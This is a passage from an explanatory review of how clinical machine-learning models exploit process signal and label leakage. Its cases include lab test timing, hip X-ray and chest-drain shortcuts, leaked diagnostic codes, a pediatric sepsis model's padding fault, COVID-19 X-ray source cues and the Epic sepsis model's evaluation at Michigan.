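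They first considered only whether the patient had had the test, ignoring the result and the timing. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, having an order for the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and the association was especially strong for blood gas tests. For the other 22, patients who had the test were less likely to die. These included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. The association between an order and survival therefore depends on why doctors usually order that test.

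The researchers then compared test results with test timing as predictors. For each test, one model used the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low, and another used the hour and day of the order and the time since the previous test. Both models also used the patient's age, sex and race.

Using pairs of consecutive tests, the researchers could compare how well a test's result and its timing predicted three-year survival for 210 kinds of test. For 36 of these, neither improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 (68%) of the remaining 174. For 127 of the 210, a model with both did better than a model with either alone, so timing and results were not simply substitutes.

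The white blood cell count shows how this can happen. White cells fight infection, and a normal count is roughly 4,000 to 10,000 per microlitre. When the timing of the test is ignored, survival follows the pattern a doctor would expect, with 94.3% of patients surviving after a normal count, 86.7% after a low count and 87.9% after a high one. But the pattern changes when Agniel and colleagues compare normal counts taken at worrying times with abnormal counts taken at ordinary times.

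| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 4 am | 85.4% | Tested at 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Tested on Sunday | 87.8% | Tested on Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day since the last count | 78.9% | At least a year since the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The hour of a blood test is linked to survival, although drawing blood at 4 am is not itself dangerous. Doctors generally see only sick patients at that hour, and they seldom repeat a blood count within a day unless they are worried. Many of the early-morning tests came from inpatients. Separating them from outpatients and emergency patients explained some of the link, but not all of it.

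Timing was more predictive than the result for 118 tests, but each comparison used only one kind of test, with no information about diagnoses, medicines or other results. Agniel and colleagues kept the models simple to make the comparison fair. The timing of a 4 am order can reflect everything the doctor saw and heard at the bedside, while the laboratory result is a single number. Timing might add less to a model that includes the patient's full history.

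Much of timing's advantage also came from the interval between tests. When the researchers used one test per patient instead of two, the best single predictor was the result or its high/low flag for 126 of 248 tests, the hour for 104 and the day of the week for 14. The hour also carries some biological signal, because levels of some substances in the body rise and fall over the day. The study is still strong evidence that process signal is common in laboratory data. When the researchers predicted readmission within 30 days instead of survival, timing did better than results for 56 of 70 tests.

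### Hip X-rays in New York

Agniel and colleagues could put a test's result in one model and its hour in another because a medical record stores the two separately. An X-ray mixes biological and process signal in the same pixels, so Badgeley and colleagues needed a different method to find out what their fracture network relied on.

The 23,602 hip X-rays came from 12 machines in the Mount Sinai health system in New York, and 3% had a fracture label. The 5 patient traits were age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The 14 process variables included the department, the scanner, the technician, the priority of the order and the radiation dose.

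As described earlier, networks could predict all of these variables from the pixels, and could even predict, better than chance, how long a radiologist would take to interpret the X-ray. The radiologist had not yet read the X-ray when the technician took it, so the networks must have predicted the reading time from other information in the image, such as which machine was used.

The researchers then compared how well different kinds of information predicted fracture, leaving out anything staff would not have known when the image was taken.

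| Information given to the model | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| X-ray image | 0.78 |
| Patient traits | 0.79 |
| Process variables | 0.89 |
| Image and patient traits | 0.86 |
| Image, patient traits and process variables | 0.91 |

A model that used process variables without the hip image performed much better than one that used only the image. Adding the image to the process variables did not improve performance, which suggests that those variables already contained most of the information the network got from the image.

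To test this directly, Badgeley and colleagues tested the same image network on different sets of patients. Each set combined all 207 X-rays with fractures from the test data with a similar number without fractures. They first picked the X-rays without fractures at random, then from patients who resembled the fracture patients in age and sex, then in all five traits, and finally in the process variables as well. Matching makes a variable useless as a cue because it no longer differs between the groups, but a fracture would remain just as visible.

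| Comparison X-rays | AUC of the image network |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and process variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the network did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Its earlier success had apparently come from recognising the kind of patient who has a fracture and how the hospital handles such patients. Matching only on age and sex, which is more common, would not have revealed this.

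The fall from 0.76 to 0.67 may not be due to patient traits alone. Matching on pain and falls happened to even out the fracture rates of the two most-used scanners. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that staff send patients with different symptoms to different machines. If so, matching on symptoms also removes some process signal.

The network's design probably contributed to the result, because it gave the network plenty of information about the scanner and perhaps very little about fractures. The researchers shrank every X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which can blur a thin crack. They then processed it with a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced the output to ten numbers that captured the largest differences between images. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. The training data also included only 572 X-rays with fractures, and a program extracted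 the labels from radiologists' reports. The experiment shows how a model can reach 0.78 without detecting fractures, but it doesn't show that X-ray models in general work this way.

### The Adelaide model

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a better fracture detector, which William Gale and colleagues had built at the University of Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 with both randomly chosen and matched comparison X-rays.

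The Adelaide test was less demanding because it had fewer recorded variables to match on, so the network could in principle have used an unrecorded process cue. It is much more likely that the network detected broken bones. To explain an AUC of 0.99 on its own, a process cue would have to separate fractures from non-fractures almost perfectly, and in New York all the process variables together reached only 0.89.

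Its mistakes fit this explanation, because a model that detects cracks should miss faint ones more often. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network trained on the Adelaide X-rays, with the same AUC, caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of those a radiologist had classed as subtle.

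The two projects differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Gale's team had about twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed fractures. All of its patients came from emergency departments, whereas the New York patients also came from wards and outpatient clinics, so the New York network had more differences in patient handling to learn from. People had checked some of the Adelaide labels by hand. Gale's team also used one network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it, then passed the crop to a second network at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Cropping removes the edges of the image, where traces of the machine often appear, and the higher resolution preserves fine cracks.

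### Counting the same evidence twice

The New York network's AUC of 0.78 is well above chance, but a radiologist would combine its output with other information, such as the patient's age and whether there had been a fall. If the network has already used this information, the radiologist may count it twice, as with the age-only flag described earlier.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with naive Bayes, which multiplies the evidence from each source as if the sources were independent. They chose it to imitate a clinician who doesn't know what the network's output is based on. For comparison, they trained a combined model on all the sources together, so it could learn where they overlap.

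| Information | Without the image | Image added as if independent | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient traits | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient traits and process variables | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The simulated clinician did better with the network than without it, but not as well as the combined model. The loss from double counting was only 0.01 to 0.02.

These small losses probably understate the problem, because the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture and a "priority" order multiplies the odds of one by 4. The probability for a patient with a priority order is then 11%. Suppose also that a network flags exactly the patients with priority orders. A doctor who treats the flag as new evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and arrives at 33%. The doctor now believes the risk is three times what it really is, but the AUC is the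 same because the priority patients still rank above all the others.

A simulation also cannot replace observing radiologists at work, because some may distrust the network and give it little weight, and others may follow it without considering anything else.

### Chest drains

The process signal in the examples so far came from testing or imaging. Treatment also leaves traces, and the best-known example is the chest drain.

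A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner checked samples from ChestXray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A program had labelled the X-rays by searching the radiologists' reports for keywords. In the pneumothorax sample, 80% of the positive cases already had a drain. Often the lung no longer looked collapsed, probably because the treatment had worked.

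The label was defensible, since a patient with a drain may still count as having a pneumothorax. But a model trained on such images can learn to detect the drain. It would then be best at finding patients who have already been treated and worst at finding untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on the collection. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. A developer who saw only the overall AUC would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

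The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the network used drains, because the labels were also less reliable for patients without one. Oakden-Rayner could confirm a pneumothorax in 90% of the cases labeled positive, but in only 60% of those without a drain. Even a perfect detector would appear to do worse on cases with wrong labels. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence from two collections of X-rays. Its pneumothorax model gave higher probabilities to images with drains, for both men and women and whether or not the label was positive.

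The problem persists in newer models. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained classifiers on chest X-rays in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without a pneumothorax. They then used two test sets, one in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did, and one in which every patient except those with a pneumothorax had a drain.

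| Model | AUC when drain and label agree | AUC when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, retrained throughout | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| MedSigLIP, existing image features | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedImageInsight, existing image features | 0.898 | 0.642 |

DenseNet is a standard image network. Its AUC of 0.226 is much worse than guessing, because it usually gave a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax a higher score than a patient with an untreated pneumothorax. The other two are foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images for many uses. Kina and Petersen left these networks unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. The foundation models relied less on the drain than DenseNet did, but still relied on it considerably.

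The DenseNet had also learned something about the lungs. Kina and Petersen adjusted its outputs separately for patients with and without drains, so that both groups started from the same assumed rate of pneumothorax. After this adjustment, the AUC was 0.73 on both test sets. The adjustment works only if someone has recorded which patients have drains. The experiment was also limited because it used a deliberately skewed dataset, small test sets and drain labels that came mostly from another classifier.

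Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain a healthcare process variable. This fits the definition here, because the drain is visible as a result of staff inserting it. But staff usually inserted it because they already knew the diagnosis, so it also partly resembles label leakage.

### Is it cheating?

Lasko and colleagues object to calling the use of such cues cheating, because radiologists also want to know who ordered a film and why. They add that pathologists want to know where in the body a tissue sample came from and what led to the biopsy. They see no reason why a model shouldn't use such information if it can infer it from its input.

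This is a good argument that process signal can be useful and legitimate. The accuracy it adds is real as long as the hospital keeps working the same way. Agniel and colleagues similarly argue that a test order at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and intuition, which the record often doesn't contain in any other form. Some developers openly rely on process signal, with models built only on what clinicians do or an early-warning system based on how nurses document their patients.

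The comparison with radiologists is weaker on other points, because nobody can tell from the output of a network like the one in New York how much of it came from the bone and how much from the priority of the order. A radiologist who asks why a colleague ordered an X-ray knows the answer and can take it into account or set it aside. Badgeley and colleagues think this difference matters little if a model makes the decision alone, but it matters a great deal if the model advises someone who already has the same information and could count it twice.

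A radiologist who knows that a doctor suspects a fracture looks harder at the bone and reports what is there. If the radiologist instead reported only that a fracture was likely because the doctor had marked the order as urgent, the report might well be right more often than chance, but it would be useless to the doctor. A model that has learned only from process signal outputs this kind of answer as a probability.

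The reply also doesn't show that the information will be available when a model is most needed. Hospitals often want a model to detect trouble before the staff do, when there is no suspicion yet for it to pick up. Yang and colleagues cite an evaluation of an early version of the sepsis model from Epic, a health-record software company. Its AUC was 0.62 when the evaluators counted all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, no better than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment.

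Yang and colleagues explain that an earlier cut-off also changes which patients and hours remain in the test, so the difference between these scores doesn't measure only how much the model relied on clinicians' actions. An updated version of the model did not show the same weakness. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 in the ordinary evaluation, and 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluation ended at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came before the patient met the criteria. A model used in a hospital full of process signal can therefore still perform well on predictions made before the first recorded sign of suspicion, but developers have to test this for each model.

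## Label leakage: when the input already contains the answer

A model could have a 4 am test order while the patient is still in the hospital, but a billing code that a clerk enters after the patient has died is label leakage, because it doesn't exist yet when the prediction is needed.

The standard definition of leakage, from Kaufman and colleagues' *Leakage in data mining* (2012), is the introduction of information about the target (what the model has to predict) that should not legitimately be available to the model. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which information is legitimate. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a model that predicts illness in people who miss a lot of work. The link is real, but the illness causes the absences, so they don't help predict who will fall ill.

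According to Rosset and colleagues, a useful cue can be a legitimate input even if it doesn't cause the condition. Whether it is legitimate depends on how people will use the model, so the same information can be a proper input to one model and a leak in another. Last year's absences, for example, would be a reasonable input to a forecast of next year's illness.

### Leakage and patient overlap

Researchers also use "leakage" for a different fault, in which the same patients are in both the training and test data. Lasko and colleagues cite CheXNet, a network for reading chest X-rays, whose developers originally split their data by image and not by patient. One of a patient's X-rays could therefore be in the training data and another in the test data. A network can then score well by recognising the patient, perhaps from the shape of the ribs, and repeating the label it learned.

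If a patient's X-rays appear in both the training and test data, the test is faulty, although the X-rays themselves are legitimate inputs. Developers can solve this problem by keeping all of a patient's images in the same part of the data. CheXNet's developers did so, but the network still performed worse at other hospitals.

Keeping each patient in only one part of the data does not remove label leakage, because the fault is in the inputs or the label. Ramadan and colleagues excluded from their test data every patient who also had an admission in the training data, and their models still scored very highly. In *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, a project on predicting blood results in intensive care, the researchers separated patients in this way. When predicting a result for a given hour, they also withheld all blood gas and metabolic results from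 that hour and the hour before.

### Codes from after the prediction time

The most direct leak is information that nobody had at prediction time. Ramadan and colleagues describe a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, the patient goes into septic shock, and several days later the patient has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, the record mentions only abdominal pain. After the stay, trained coders read the notes and assign a diagnostic code to each condition, including the cardiac arrest. A model that receives the final list of codes as if it had existed on the first day can easily predict the death.

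The researchers tested how well a model can do with such a list alone, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients who came to the emergency department or intensive care unit of a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. It contained 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients, and 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. The researchers split the admissions by date and trained three common types of model, excluding vital signs, laboratory results and medicines.

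The three AUCs were 0.971, 0.973 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used the same database and many more kinds of information. The codes most strongly associated with death in one of the models show why.

| Diagnostic code | Odds ratio for death in hospital |
|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain, with deep coma | 390 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 |
| Brain death | 113 |
| Palliative care | 98 |

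An odds ratio of 98 would raise a patient's risk of death from 2% to about 67%. The code for brain death records almost the same thing as the label. The code for palliative care usually means that doctors had already judged the patient gravely ill, so the model's prediction repeats their conclusion. The other two models also relied heavily on the codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders.

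Superficial injury to the cornea, the clear front of the eye, has no obvious connection with dying, but its code ranked 17th in importance in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians take the trouble to document such a minor problem when a patient is fairly stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death. If they are right, this is process signal in a variable that also leaks the outcome. They did not test the explanation, and the ranking shows only how much the model relied on the code. Still, the explanation is a reason to doubt that deleting the obviously fatal codes would be enough, because which minor conditions clinicians record may also depend on how the stay went.

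The AUC of 0.97 does not measure how much the leak added, because some codes describe long-term conditions, such as diabetes, that doctors often know about when the patient arrives. A model limited to those codes would also have predicted some of the deaths, but the study did not include one for comparison.

The mistake is common in published research. Ramadan and colleagues went through studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with the most cited per year, until they had 100 that built prediction models. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnostic codes from that stay as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against this. The researchers did not measure how much the codes improved each study's results, and they covered only these two databases. They suspect the problem is at least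 as common in hospitals' private data, which usually have less documentation, but they have no direct evidence.

### Inputs that define the label

A model can also receive the answer without any information from the future, if someone calculated the label from the inputs. This is the case in two public datasets on autism, which Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, audited. One has 1,054 records of toddlers and the other 6,075 records of older children, adolescents and adults. Each record includes the answers to ten screening questions, coded as 0 or 1, and a label that says whether the person has autistic traits. For the toddlers, the label follows exactly from the answers:

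label = 1 if *A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*₁₀ > 3, and 0 otherwise

A model can get every label right just by adding up the ten questionnaire answers and putting the threshold between 3 and 4. In the other dataset, a threshold of 6 approximately reproduces the label. Earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95% on such data, and some implied that their models could detect or diagnose autism.

Ben Ammar and Karamti then removed the questionnaire and kept only background information, such as age, sex, a history of jaundice and whether a relative had autism. The AUC was 0.766, and using more complex models made little difference. Even this score may be slightly too high, because the researchers had merged the two datasets, so a person's age showed which questionnaire, and therefore which threshold, had produced the label.

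The ten answers leak the label here because the label is only the result of the same questionnaire. They would be legitimate and probably very useful inputs if the label were a clinician's independent diagnosis.

Models of chronic kidney disease often have a partial version of this problem. Doctors diagnose the disease mainly by estimating the kidneys' filtration rate from creatinine in the blood and measuring albumin, a protein, in the urine. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI models for the disease. In 122 of them, the model only estimated whether the patient had the disease at the time, and many such models used the laboratory values that define it. A model that predicts kidney disease from a high creatinine result adds little to the laboratory report. The leak is only partial because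 the abnormality has to last for at least three months, which a single result cannot establish.

Only 46 of the studies clearly predicted a future outcome, and for that task the same measurements are legitimate. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, an older statistical formula, uses age, sex, filtration rate and urinary albumin to estimate the risk that someone with chronic kidney disease will develop kidney failure. Nobody could calculate that outcome from the inputs, because it has not happened yet.

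Sometimes another input contains the defining value. Hospitals combine laboratory results into risk scores, so the researchers who predicted blood results in intensive care also excluded any score that directly included the result they were predicting. A label can also depend partly on what doctors do. If a hospital's definition of sepsis requires a blood culture or antibiotics, a model that receives the orders for them has part of the label. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends repeating the analysis with a definition that leaves out antibiotics, to check whether the model's performance depends on them.

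Deleting the answer from the inputs can leave a gap that is just as informative. In a 2008 contest, entrants had to identify the records of patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. The organisers removed the pneumonia codes from the data. If a patient had no other diagnosis, the record was still marked as concerning a medical condition but listed none. Every such record in the test data was a positive case.

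Rosset and colleagues won the contest with an AUC of 0.88. They estimated that the gap alone was enough to reach 0.84, higher than the runner-up's 0.83. They had noticed the gap and given their model a special input for it, but the model still reached 0.88 without that input, probably because it could detect the gap from the other inputs. A team unaware of the leak could therefore have benefited from it just as much.

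### Hospital stays cut at different points

Lasko and colleagues list a common leak that comes from a natural way of choosing training records for sepsis prediction. The records of patients who developed sepsis run from admission until it began, while other patients' records cover the whole stay. Events from the end of a stay, such as coming off a ventilator, will then occur mostly in the records of patients without sepsis. The time since admission also becomes a cue.

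In *A case study on deep learning label leakage*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023) found a leak of this kind in their own model, which predicted whether children in Duke University's hospitals would develop sepsis within six hours. It had an AUC of 0.936 on held-out patients and 0.937 on 6,545 stays from a later period. The team then ran a two-month silent trial, in which the model made live predictions that bedside clinicians did not see. They expected about 2 alarms a day and got about 30. The model raised an alarm for almost every patient in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

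The explanation was the length of the records. Children with sepsis stayed in hospital for 460 hours on average, and the others for 77. But the team had cut each septic child's record when the child met the criteria for sepsis, which reduced the average length of those records to 40 hours. The network needed records of equal length, so the team filled the shorter ones with zeros up to 168 hours. A 40-hour record was therefore 76% zeros, and a 77-hour record was 54% zeros.

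Layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values, let the network use this difference as a cue. It learned to treat a short record as a sign of sepsis, although septic children had the longest stays. In live use, every record is short at first, and an hour after arrival it is 99% zeros.

The team retrained the network without layer normalisation, and the AUC fell to 0.782. A second measure, which reflects how many of the patients a model flags have the condition, fell from 0.440 to 0.01. These drops give only a rough estimate of the leak's effect, because removing layer normalisation also changes how a network learns, and the records still contained the zeros.

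The test on later patients had not exposed the fault because the model received their records all at once, whereas hospital data arrive hour by hour. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, allege leakage in another model, which predicted who would develop high blood pressure and had done very well on data from the year after its training data.

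### Positive and negative cases from different sources

Patient numbers predicted cancer in the Chinese mammography collection, and they had done so earlier in data from the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest. The organisers supplied measurements from the mammograms of 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, noticed that the patients' identification numbers fell into separate ranges. Cancer was present in 36% of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, compared with 1% of the 414 patients with numbers between 100,000 and 500,000. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to obtain more cancer cases.

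One of the contest's tasks was to list as many patients as possible who did not have cancer, and a single mistake meant disqualification. The team's models could typically list about 200 patients in the training data before they included someone with cancer, but about 1,100 when they also used the identification number.

Deleting the patient number would not have removed the leak. Perlich and colleagues used the image measurements alone to predict which range a patient's number fell in. They used only non-cancerous spots, so that the cancers could not reveal the range. The AUC was 0.865 for one range and 0.75 for another. Any reasonable model could therefore partly infer where a case came from, and with it the chance of cancer, even if its developers had never looked at the numbers.

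Rosset and colleagues, who include the same team, argue that whether a model should use the source depends on how patients came to be in each group. If patients were in a group because they had cancer, the group reveals the diagnosis. But a model meant for two regions with different cancer rates could legitimately use a patient's region.

In some early datasets for detecting COVID-19, all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative ones came from ChestXray14, the single-hospital American collection in which Oakden-Rayner found the chest drains. An X-ray was in the positive group because somebody already knew the patient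 had COVID-19, so any trace that identified an image's source also identified its label.

The network did very well on held-out X-rays from the same two sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. If performance means the margin above guessing (an AUC of 0.5), halving it would lower an AUC of 0.98 to 0.74.

The Spanish data were supposed to be a fairer test, because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region and the same research team had published them. But a network trained on these data also generalized poorly, doing well on held-out Spanish X-rays and badly on the others. The negative Spanish X-rays came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

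DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler networks did not transfer better. Another possible reason was that X-rays in scientific papers may show unusually clear signs of COVID-19, while some Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps nothing visible in their lungs. However, the drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

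To find the cues, the researchers made heat maps, which often highlighted the edges of the image, arrows, and the letters that mark left or right. Swapping these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray moved the network's predictions towards the opposite label, and did so more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the network used how patients were positioned.

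The X-rays also contained real signs of COVID-19. When the researchers trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, it altered the lungs in a way that fits the disease, and also changed the letters and borders. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease. This is more a judgement than a measurement, because half of the performance disappeared on new data and they attribute an unknown part of the rest to cues that work in both datasets, such as positioning.

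### Why "use nothing from the future" is not enough

The usual advice for avoiding leakage is to give a model nothing from the future. Rosset and colleagues state a strict version. If a model makes a prediction at time *t* and the outcome is settled only at *t* + Δ*t*, every input must have the value it had at time *t*, unaffected by anything that happened or was recorded afterwards. They say this guarantees there is no leakage, although it is often hard to achieve in databases that staff keep updating.

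The guarantee covers only future outcomes, so it does not help with the autism questionnaires or the COVID-19 X-rays, where the label describes the patient's present state. The guarantee also requires much more than checking the date of each measurement. Every measurement in the septic children's records preceded the onset of sepsis, but the time of onset determined where each record ended.

Information about timing can also be misleading. American hospitals flag diagnostic codes for conditions that were present on admission, but the flag is not a reliable way to find the codes that a model may use. Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders add it after they have assigned the codes. It shows that the patient had the condition on arrival, but not that anyone knew about it then. Ramadan and colleagues recommend relying on when the hospital's system stored each piece of data. They also want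 papers to state where each type of input came from and when it became available.

Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* that avoiding leakage requires more nuance than the common "no time machine" rule provides. They propose considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of a model's predictions, and describe some leakage as appropriate. If we take these three terms in their ordinary sense, the cases above show why each matters.

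Cadence is how often a model makes predictions. A lactate result from the fifth hour is future information for a model that runs once, at admission, but a model that runs every hour can legitimately use it from the fifth hour onwards. Suresh Balu and Mark Sendak, who co-wrote the framework, also worked on the Duke sepsis model, whose fault became visible only when data arrived as fast as it does in real use.

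Whether an input leaks the label depends on what the model is for. A hospital counting last year's sepsis patients can use discharge codes because the stays are over. The same codes would leak the answer in a model meant to raise an alarm during the stay.

Applicability concerns the patients and moments for which a prediction is useful. Lasko and colleagues note that sepsis can be clinically obvious, with a fever and a racing heart, before anyone formally records it. A model that relies on these signs uses no future information, but its warning comes too late to be of much use. The same problem arises when a doctor has already started antibiotics for suspected sepsis, so developers have to decide whether to include patients already receiving treatment in the test.

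## Cues that fit more than one kind

Including or excluding patients already receiving treatment can make the same model look good or useless, as happened with the early version of Epic's sepsis model mentioned above. That example also shows that a cue can be process signal in one use of a model and label leakage in another.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of these stays (4.9%).

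The model is a logistic regression that Epic developed with data from three other healthcare organisations. Its inputs include antibiotics. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the Michigan hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6.

The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The latest was discharge, and the next was the moment the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The earliest also excluded any scores after the first sign of treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture.

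| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of septic patients flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, a flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient, so the flag gave no useful warning. This cut-off matters because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of the four orders before the criteria were met.

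An earlier cut-off can also lower the AUC because the model has less information. Septic patients had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders when they met the criteria, but 22 at the first sign of treatment. Kamran and colleagues therefore sorted these patients into five groups by the number of orders they had when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before patients met the criteria, although the gap was smaller for patients with more orders.

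A comparison model used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria to 0.51 before treatment, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the Epic model gained from clinicians' suspicions. It may be too low, because nursing scores can also reflect worry about a patient.

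The scoring method may explain part of both drops. The highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within 5 hours, whereas patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, so many of them probably had more scores. This could help explain why an AUC was slightly below 0.5.

The researchers also tried each type of order as the cut-off on its own. The AUC was 0.61 before the first order for fluids and 0.53 before the first blood culture, a test for microbes in the blood. Doctors may order a culture because they strongly suspect sepsis, so the culture result fits the idea that the model was detecting their suspicion. The result for fluids is less informative because only 29% of septic patients had such an order, typically at about the time they met the criteria.

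The study is convincing evidence that the model gave no useful warning at Michigan before clinicians became suspicious, but weaker evidence about why. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and reported that the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower and that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

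Both sets of results could be right. An alert that only repeats one doctor's suspicion may still speed up treatment by making a nurse or pharmacist aware of that suspicion. But those benefits would also depend on the workflow around the model, so they don't show that the scores contained anything the clinicians had not already noticed.

The updated version did much better on the same kind of test. However, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original in August 2025.

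### One blood culture, two kinds of cue

Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at 10:00 and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis 46 minutes later, the median gap at Michigan. When the model updates its score at 10:20, the order is already on record.

A manager planning tonight's intensive care beds wants to know which patients will meet the criteria. For this use, the order is process signal, because it is good evidence that a patient will meet them and it doesn't matter to the manager that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

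The doctor wants a warning about patients whom nobody suspects yet. Those patients have no culture order, so a model that relies on such orders cannot find them. Including the 10:20 score in a test for this purpose would credit the model with a suspicion that clinicians already had. For this use, the order is label leakage, as Kamran and colleagues also call it. The patient, order, time and label are the same for both uses, but the AUC of 0.62 is more relevant to the manager and the 0.47 to the doctor.

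The order can also be leakage for the manager if the definition of sepsis includes it. One of the two definitions in the Michigan study requires signs of inflammation and a failing organ within six hours of each other, regardless of what doctors order. Wong and colleagues used another definition, Sepsis-3, which requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected only if staff ordered a culture of a body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics.

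Under this definition, a patient whose sepsis everybody misses does not count as having it, because there was no culture and no antibiotic. If a model flags that patient, the flag counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covered only sepsis that clinicians eventually treated. The updated model's good results before the first sign of suspicion therefore show only that it can be ahead of clinicians for patients whose sepsis they later recognise.

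The label's onset time can also be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, using descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). For these cases, a model that predicts onset within the next six hours, as the Duke model did, would typically give its first correct warning about an hour after the clinicians would have started treatment.

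The survey probably overstates how early clinicians act on a ward, because all eight patients had sepsis and prescribing too soon in a questionnaire can't harm anyone. But the Michigan records also show clinicians acting early. Among septic patients with an order for antibiotics, half had it at least 55 minutes before they met the criteria, and a quarter at least 11 hours before. The two studies define sepsis differently, so the times are not directly comparable.

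### Asthma and pneumonia

A blood-culture order is clearly a staff action, but asthma is harder to classify. It seems to be a biological cue because it is a condition of the patient's lungs, but in a well-known set of pneumonia records, it predicted survival because of how hospitals treated patients who had it.

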